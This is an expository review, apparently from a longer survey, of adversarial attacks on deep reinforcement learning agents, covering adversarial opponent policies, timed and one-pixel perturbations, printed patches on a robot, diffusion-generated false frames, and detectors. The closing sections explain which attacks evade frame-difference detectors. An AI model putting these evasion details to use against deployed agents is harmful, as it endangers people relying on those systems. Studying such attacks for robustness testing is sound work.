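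In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up but won 86 per cent of episodes, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value. The runner then won 99 per cent of its games against the adversarial blocker, so physical obstruction cannot explain the losses. Opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1 per cent of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the losses either.

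These experiments show that an attacker can exploit an agent without editing its input. The attacker must control another player, however, so the method can't replace pixel attacks in games such as Seaquest and Breakout, which have no second player. The victims also received joint positions and contact forces rather than images, so the results are weak evidence about whether natural-looking screens could mislead an Atari agent in the same way.

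*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes monitoring and overwriting an agent's observations or rewards as "highly impractical" because of the overhead. The FGSM timings show that the computing overhead is small for a single Atari agent, but gaining the necessary access is harder.

### Compromised cameras and software

Defenders of the threat model reply that attackers can break into the systems that carry images to an agent. Xiao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could plant malware in the software that processes camera images or renders a simulation, or tamper with a wireless link between a robot and its computer. Inkawhich and colleagues describe a vehicle that sends its camera feed to a server, where the agent chooses the next action.

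The benefit of a small perturbation to an attacker depends on which part of the system is compromised. Malware running alongside the network could change pixels by fractions of a grey level and rewrite stored frames, but it might also be able to replace the agent's actions directly. An attacker who controls only the camera or its link has more reason to use a perturbation, since the actions may travel by another channel. That attacker usually has to work with 8-bit colour values, alter each frame before the agent stores it, and overcome any compression or encryption.

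Xiao and colleagues consider changes to the environment, such as a different road surface, a more realistic danger than perturbed frames because the attacker doesn't have to modify the agent's software. Their classification lists no attack on observations as physically feasible. Huang and colleagues suggest that someone could paint a road to confuse a car, but paint would change only part of the scene, not every pixel.

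### The attack as a stand-in for error or the worst case

Another defence is that the perturbation could represent sensor errors rather than an attacker, or could help to find the worst outcome among all inputs close to the clean one.

The gradient attack is far too pessimistic as a model of ordinary sensor noise. Random signs would change the linear agent's action at an epsilon of 0.001 only if the shift were about 119 standard deviations from the average. Kos and Song's comparison with noise also supports this. A good score under FGSM would be reassuring about small sensor errors, but noise may be unlikely to cause failure even in an agent that scores badly.

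Many real errors also exceed the limit, since a dead pixel, glare or a slightly tilted camera can change individual pixels by far more than 1/255. Inkawhich and colleagues found that uniform random noise alone significantly harmed agents trained on clean Atari frames. They attributed this to the frames' lack of natural variation, and attacked only agents that had trained with noise. A developer concerned about sensor errors can test an agent on them directly, without computing a gradient.

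A stronger defence of assuming this access is that the attacks test the worst case. Qiaoben and colleagues treat attacks on observations as a way to assess robustness, and Gleave recommends adversarial testing for safety-critical agents. The worst case is at least as bad as any attack a tester finds, whether or not anyone would carry it out. The tester owns the agent, so they can access its weights and memory.

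This defence doesn't justify every choice of perturbation. Gleave and colleagues cite an argument by Uesato and colleagues that small-norm limits are only a convenient local approximation of the true worst-case risk. A limit of 1/255 per pixel excludes larger changes that could happen, such as an opponent lying on the ground. The limit also allows inputs that a deployed agent may never receive. A system that stores 8-bit frames can't receive a change of 0.001, and an old frame won't have a different perturbation at each decision unless the memory is modified.

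Allowing these impossible inputs makes the test stricter. An agent that provably withstands every input within the perturbation limit also withstands the possible ones, but an agent that fails the test might have failed only on inputs it could never meet. To check, a tester can rerun the attack, perturbing each frame only once, before it enters the stack, and rounding the result to 8 bits.

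## Whether every pixel and every frame must be changed

Qu and colleagues consider attacks on every pixel of every frame "too intensive to be of much practical relevance", for several reasons. Changing a few pixels seems easier to do in the physical world, such as by putting a sticker on a stop sign. The attacker may lack the communication budget to attack at every time step. A defender is less likely to notice a few attacks than constant ones. Many frames also barely affect the reward.

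Qu and colleagues don't quantify the communication budget, but it is small for an Atari agent. An FGSM perturbation is essentially one sign per pixel, so the newest frame needs about 7,056 bits, or 882 bytes. At 15 decisions a second, that is 106 kilobits a second, less than an ordinary music stream. An attacker who uses one fixed pattern of signs only has to send the 882 bytes once, and malware on the agent's computer doesn't need a link. Testing the other reasons requires experiments.

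### Perturbing fewer frames

Kos and Song tried three ways of doing less work against their A3C agent in Pong, all with FGSM at an epsilon of 0.001.

- They perturbed every tenth frame and left the rest clean. This took about 125 perturbed frames per episode and was not very effective.
- They computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and added it to the following nine frames as well. This worked as well as computing one for every frame.
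- They perturbed a frame only if the critic's value for the clean frame was above 1.4. This took about 120 perturbed frames per episode and did much more harm than the 125 evenly spaced ones.

Reusing a perturbation saves computation, but the attacker still has to alter every frame. Reuse probably works because consecutive frames of Pong are so similar that most of the gradient's signs stay correct.

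The toy game of Pong suggests why evenly spaced attacks work badly. The agent can recover from ten wrong moves per rally, and an attack on every tenth decision causes only three wrong moves before the ball arrives. The agent then loses the point only if one of them falls on the last decision, which happens about one time in ten. An attacker who recognises that decision needs to perturb only one frame per rally, or 21 per episode. Kos and Song's value rule perturbed about six frames for each of the 21 points needed to lose a game.

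The agent in this experiment received one frame at a time. In the standard set-up, the agent sees a stack of the last four frames, so a perturbed frame stays in its input for four decisions. Perturbing every tenth frame would then affect four decisions in ten, with three clean frames in the stack each time. Perturbing frames at regular intervals might therefore do more harm to an agent that sees stacked frames. The experiment also covers only one game, one training algorithm and one value threshold.

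### Choosing the moment

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin et al., 2017) also proposed choosing when to attack. Xiao and colleagues describe this *strategically timed attack* as selecting frames by how strongly the policy prefers its best action to its worst. The perturbation is still white-box and covers the whole input. Other researchers have used different rules for choosing frames.

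| Source | The attacker strikes when |
|---|---|
| Kos and Song | The critic's value V(s) is above a threshold |
| Lin and co-authors | The agent strongly prefers its best action to its worst |
| Qu and colleagues | The entropy of the action probabilities is below a threshold |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues | The gap between the highest and lowest Q-values is among the largest so far |

The entropy in this table is −Σ pₐ log pₐ / log m, where m is the number of actions. It is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 when all actions are equally likely. In Pong, Qu and colleagues found that the entropy was low when the ball was close to the paddle and near 1 when it was far away.

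The rules can select different frames. V(s) measures how well the game is going, and it stays high after the ball has passed the opponent, when nothing the agent does can affect the point. Entropy can be misleading when several actions have the same effect. An agent that is certain to move up, but divides its probability equally between two "up" actions out of six, has an entropy of 0.39, so an attacker with a threshold of 0.3 would skip that frame. The gap in Q-values is the closest to what the attacker needs, because it estimates how much reward a wrong action could lose, but it overstates the possible damage if the perturbation can't make the agent choose the worst action.

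Entropy is especially unreliable for DQN agents. In the earlier example with one Q-value of 1.0 and five of 0.9, the entropy after the softmax is 0.9996. Qu and colleagues found that their DQN agents in Pong and Seaquest kept most of their scores until the threshold was close to 1. They attribute this to the rule selecting few frames, so the result isn't evidence that DQN agents are more robust.

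Xiao and colleagues tested whether it matters which frames are used to compute a fixed pattern. In TORCS, they computed it from a fifth of the first 60 frames, with epsilon set to 0.05. The agent's reward fell from 571 to 30 when they used the frames whose Q-values varied most between actions, but only to 303 when they used those whose Q-values varied least. In both cases, the attacker still applied the pattern to nearly every frame.

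The number of frames an attacker must alter depends on the game. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested the attack that redraws part of the scene, first altering every frame and then at most a quarter of them. In Pong, an ordinary DQN agent scored −21.0 when every frame was altered and −20.8 when at most a quarter were. In Freeway, the scores were 1.2 and 19.6, compared with 34.1 without an attack. This fits the difference between the two games described earlier.

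In 2026, He and colleagues approached timing differently, using a transformer that processes several lengths of history at once. The short windows are meant to change the agent's next action, and the long ones to make successive perturbations work towards the same drop in total reward. They also train a network to estimate how much a perturbation in a given state will reduce later reward. They use this estimate to shape the perturbation, but an attacker could presumably also use it to skip frames where the estimated reduction is small.

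### Changing one pixel

Qu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for attacks on a few pixels. The algorithm improves a set of candidate solutions by selection, recombination and random change. For an attack on n pixels, the search runs as follows.

1. The attacker generates ten random candidates. Each specifies a row, a column and a change in value for each of the n pixels.
2. The attacker submits the altered inputs to the agent and reads the action probabilities. A candidate's score is the probability of the best rival action minus that of the action the agent originally preferred.
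3. The best two candidates survive, and the attacker combines and mutates candidates to replace the others.
4. The search stops as soon as a score is positive, which means that the preferred action has changed, or after 400 evaluations.

The attacker doesn't need the network's gradient. The pixels can take any whole value from 0 to 255, so a change may be as large as from black to white.

The experiments covered six games (Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Q*bert and Beam Rider) and four training algorithms (DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR). ACKTR is related to A2C but limits the size of its updates. Each result is an average over 30 runs. When the attacker changed only frames with below-average entropy, changing one pixel more than halved the Breakout score for all four algorithms. Changing two pixels reduced a DQN agent's score in Q*bert from 10,000 to 0. In most games, changing four pixels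 or fewer almost eliminated the agent's score.

Qu and colleagues also reduced the number of frames they attacked. In Breakout, changing one pixel in an average of six frames cut the DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. They put this at about 1 per cent of the 535 frames in an average episode. A player has five lives in Breakout, so six frames is about one well-timed mistake per life. Losing lives sooner also shortens the game, so the percentage depends on whether the 535 frames come from clean or attacked games. Attacking 27 frames also sharply reduced the PPO agent's score.

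Whether a one-pixel attack is smaller than a dense one depends on how we measure size. The table compares FGSM on the full stack of frames with turning one black pixel white.

| Measure | FGSM, epsilon 0.001 | One pixel in one frame | The same pixel in all four frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values changed | Up to 28,224 | 1 | 4 |
| Largest change (maximum norm) | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of changes (l1) | 28.2 | 1 | 4 |
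| Straight-line distance (l2) | 0.168 | 1 | 2 |

The last column allows for the possibility that "one pixel" means the same position in all four stacked frames, since Qu and colleagues specify only a row and a column for each pixel. Either way, the attack changes far fewer values than FGSM and has a much smaller l1 norm, but it is much larger in the other two norms.

The linear agent from the earlier examples would withstand this attack, because turning one pixel from black to white would shift the gap between its two best actions by only 0.05, and its preferred action leads by 1. Real agents fail even on frames where they are confident. This and the success of the l1 version of FGSM suggest that a few pixels influence them far more than the average pixel does. Such pixels can't be very rare, because one pixel has about 1.8 million possible combinations of position and value, and the search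 finds a combination that works within 400 attempts.

These experiments measure the network's sensitivity. They don't show that anyone could carry out the attack physically, because the attacker sets an exact value at an exact position in the processed input and can choose a new position for every frame. A bright dot on a black background is also easier to see than a change of a quarter of a grey level.

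The search can also be too slow for a running game. Tekgul and Marchal's DQN agent took 0.4 ms to respond, so 400 evaluations would take 160 ms, which is longer than the time for two decisions. Qu and colleagues shortened the search by including the successful perturbation from the previous attacked frame among the initial candidates. On some frames, this perturbation worked again without further search. They tested only four frames per game, but the result agrees with Kos and Song's finding that an attacker can reuse a dense perturbation for ten frames.

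### Stickers and printed patches

A sticker gives an attacker much less control than write access to the input. The attacker prints it once, so they can't use the gradient to update its pattern for each frame. It changes only the pixels it covers. As the camera moves, the sticker covers different pixels, and its apparent size, angle and brightness change. A translucent film over the lens could affect every pixel, but it would add the same blurred pattern to each frame, so it would resemble a universal perturbation more than FGSM.

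Xiao and colleagues tested a printed patch on a robot, and believed they were the first to attack a deep reinforcement learning agent on a physical robot. They trained a DQN agent to drive a small Anki Vector robot around a closed playground using the robot's camera. The agent could go forward, turn left or turn right, and it earned 3 points of reward for moving forward and lost 10 for hitting anything.

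The patch had to work despite camera noise, colours that a printer can't reproduce exactly, and imprecise mounting. Xiao and colleagues therefore optimised the perturbed picture over many random variations. Some showed only a rectangular part of the picture, so that any part could serve as a patch, and others changed its contrast, brightness or rotation. They aimed to make the agent choose the action it rated worst on the clean picture. They then printed the perturbed picture, cut out a piece at random and placed it in the robot's view.

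The table gives the success rates over 50 viewing angles between −60 and 60 degrees.

| How the attacker obtained the gradient | Front | Left | Right | Above | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the network's weights | 55% | 33% | 37% | 42% | 48% |
| From queries | 50% | 29% | 31% | 33% | 38% |

The patch worked about half the time when it was directly in front of the robot and less often elsewhere. With 50 views per position, each rate is uncertain by about 7 percentage points. The advantage of knowing the weights could therefore be chance at any single position, although it appears in all five. The table has no control with a blank or randomly patterned sheet of paper, and an unfamiliar object in an otherwise plain playground might change some of the robot's actions by itself.

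The experiment supports Qu and colleagues' view that changing part of the picture is easier to do physically. But its patch is far larger than one pixel and has a fixed pattern, so the experiment isn't a physical version of their one-pixel attack. The 2026 tests on self-driving car platforms aren't one either, because they added the perturbation in software.

### Changing what the picture shows

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a different objection to dense perturbations. Small, bounded noise leaves the content of the picture unchanged, so tests that use only such noise miss a class of attacks. In their example from a driving simulator, PGD with a limit of 15/255 covers the picture in visible noise, but the pedestrians standing at a crossing are still in the same places.

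This matters most when a defence restores the frame before the agent sees it. One such defence, DMBP, reconstructs the true frame from the perturbed frame and the recent history, using a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures step by step. In Pong, PGD at 1/255 lowered an undefended PPO agent's score from 21 to −21. With DMBP, the agent scored 20.8 under the same attack.

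A diffusion model can also generate a new picture from pure noise, and Sun, Liu and colleagues use one this way in their attack, SHIFT.

1. Before the attack, the diffusion model learns from clean play to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions.
2. During the attack, it starts from noise and produces a frame in five steps.
3. At each step, the attacker uses a gradient to push the frame towards one that makes the agent choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state.
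4. A further adjustment keeps the frame realistic. It favours pictures that an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild clean frames, can rebuild accurately.

The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true recent frames and changes a detail, such as adding a car in Freeway so that the chicken waits. SHIFT-I starts from the frames the agent has already been shown, so it builds up a false but consistent game. The table gives average scores over ten runs with every frame attacked. SA-DQN is the agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty to resist small perturbations.

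| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN: SHIFT-O / SHIFT-I | SA-DQN: SHIFT-O / SHIFT-I | DMBP: SHIFT-O / SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 / −21.0 | −21.0 / −20.8 | −14.0 / −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 22.0 / 19.2 |
| Bank Heist | 680 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| Road Runner | 13,500 | 0 / 0 | 480 / 0 | 240 / 0 |

SHIFT therefore severely damages agents that withstand PGD. However, its generated frames can lie far outside the limit of 1/255 used to train SA-DQN, so the result does not show that SA-DQN fails against perturbations within that limit. The attacker needs access to the agent's policy and Q-values, the defence, and the true state at every step, which is at least as much access as FGSM requires.

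It is also debatable whether all of these failures are faults in the network. If a frame shows a realistic car that isn't in the game, a human player would wait too. Ordinary adversarial examples are surprising because the picture still looks the same to a person. SHIFT-I comes close to replacing the whole video, an attack that Tekgul and Marchal exclude from their threat model as too easy to detect. Sun, Liu and colleagues would answer that their frames fit the agent's past observations, so a defender who never sees the true game has little to compare them with.

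Whether an attack changes a frame's content also depends on the norm. Sun, Liu and colleagues write about norm-bounded attacks in general but tested only ones that use the maximum norm. The l1 version of FGSM added a second ball in Pong, which changes the content.

They also tested simpler changes, proposed by Korkmaz in 2023, that require no gradient. The results support the wider point that the maximum norm leaves out attacks that matter. Rotating the picture by one degree reduced the SA-DQN agent's score in Pong to −18, and shifting the picture by what appears to be a single pixel reduced the score to −21. The ball and paddles keep their positions relative to one another, so a person could still play without difficulty. DMBP did better, scoring 14.6 with the rotation and 17.8 with the shift.

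### What a defender could notice

An attack on every frame is not always easy to detect. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested two detectors on the game Freeway. Both measure how far the brightness in one frame would have to move to produce the next. One detector raises an alarm when three of these distances in a row are unusually large, and the other adds up smaller deviations over time. The two detectors agreed on every attack.

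| Attack on every frame | Limit of 1/255 | Limit of 15/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | No alarm | Alarm |
| Lower the favourite action | Alarm | Alarm |
| PA-AD | No alarm | Alarm |

Neither detector flagged SHIFT, the one-degree rotation or the small shift. Sun, Liu and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, and the margin between detected and undetected attacks seems small. The attack that makes the agent's favourite action less likely set off both detectors at 1/255 with an average difference of 0.00088, while SHIFT-O set off neither with 0.00089.

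The SHIFT paper also tested a detector designed to recognise images made by diffusion models. In Pong and Freeway, it flagged over 95 per cent of ordinary generated frames but fewer than 5 per cent of SHIFT's. The paper suggests this may be because the gradient in step 3 moves the frames away from what the diffusion model would normally produce.

Attacking fewer frames can help an attacker stay hidden, as Qu and colleagues argue, although they didn't test their attack against a detector. A single perturbed frame affects two differences, one when the perturbation appears and one when it disappears, so it can't by itself trigger an alarm that requires three in a row. The detector that adds up deviations could still respond if the attacker struck often enough.

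A universal perturbation also avoids this kind of detector, because the same pattern is present in both frames and cancels when the defender compares them, except where clipping has changed it. Other checks can find it more easily. Much of an Atari screen never changes, so a defender with one clean picture of the background could subtract it and see the pattern. Without a clean picture, the defender can still look at areas that should have a uniform colour, where even a change of one grey level leaves visible structure in the pixel values. A pattern computed separately for each frame would make those areas flicker, which both kinds of check could reveal.

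Tekgul and Marchal look for signs of an attack in the agent's actions instead. They report that their method, AD³ (action distribution divergence detector), detects all known adversarial perturbations of agents, including their own universal ones. Such a detector can detect an attack only after the agent behaves unusually. That should work well against an attacker who changes hundreds of actions per episode, but an attacker who causes one wrong move just before the ball arrives would leave much less evidence, and the agent would lose the point before the attack could be detected.
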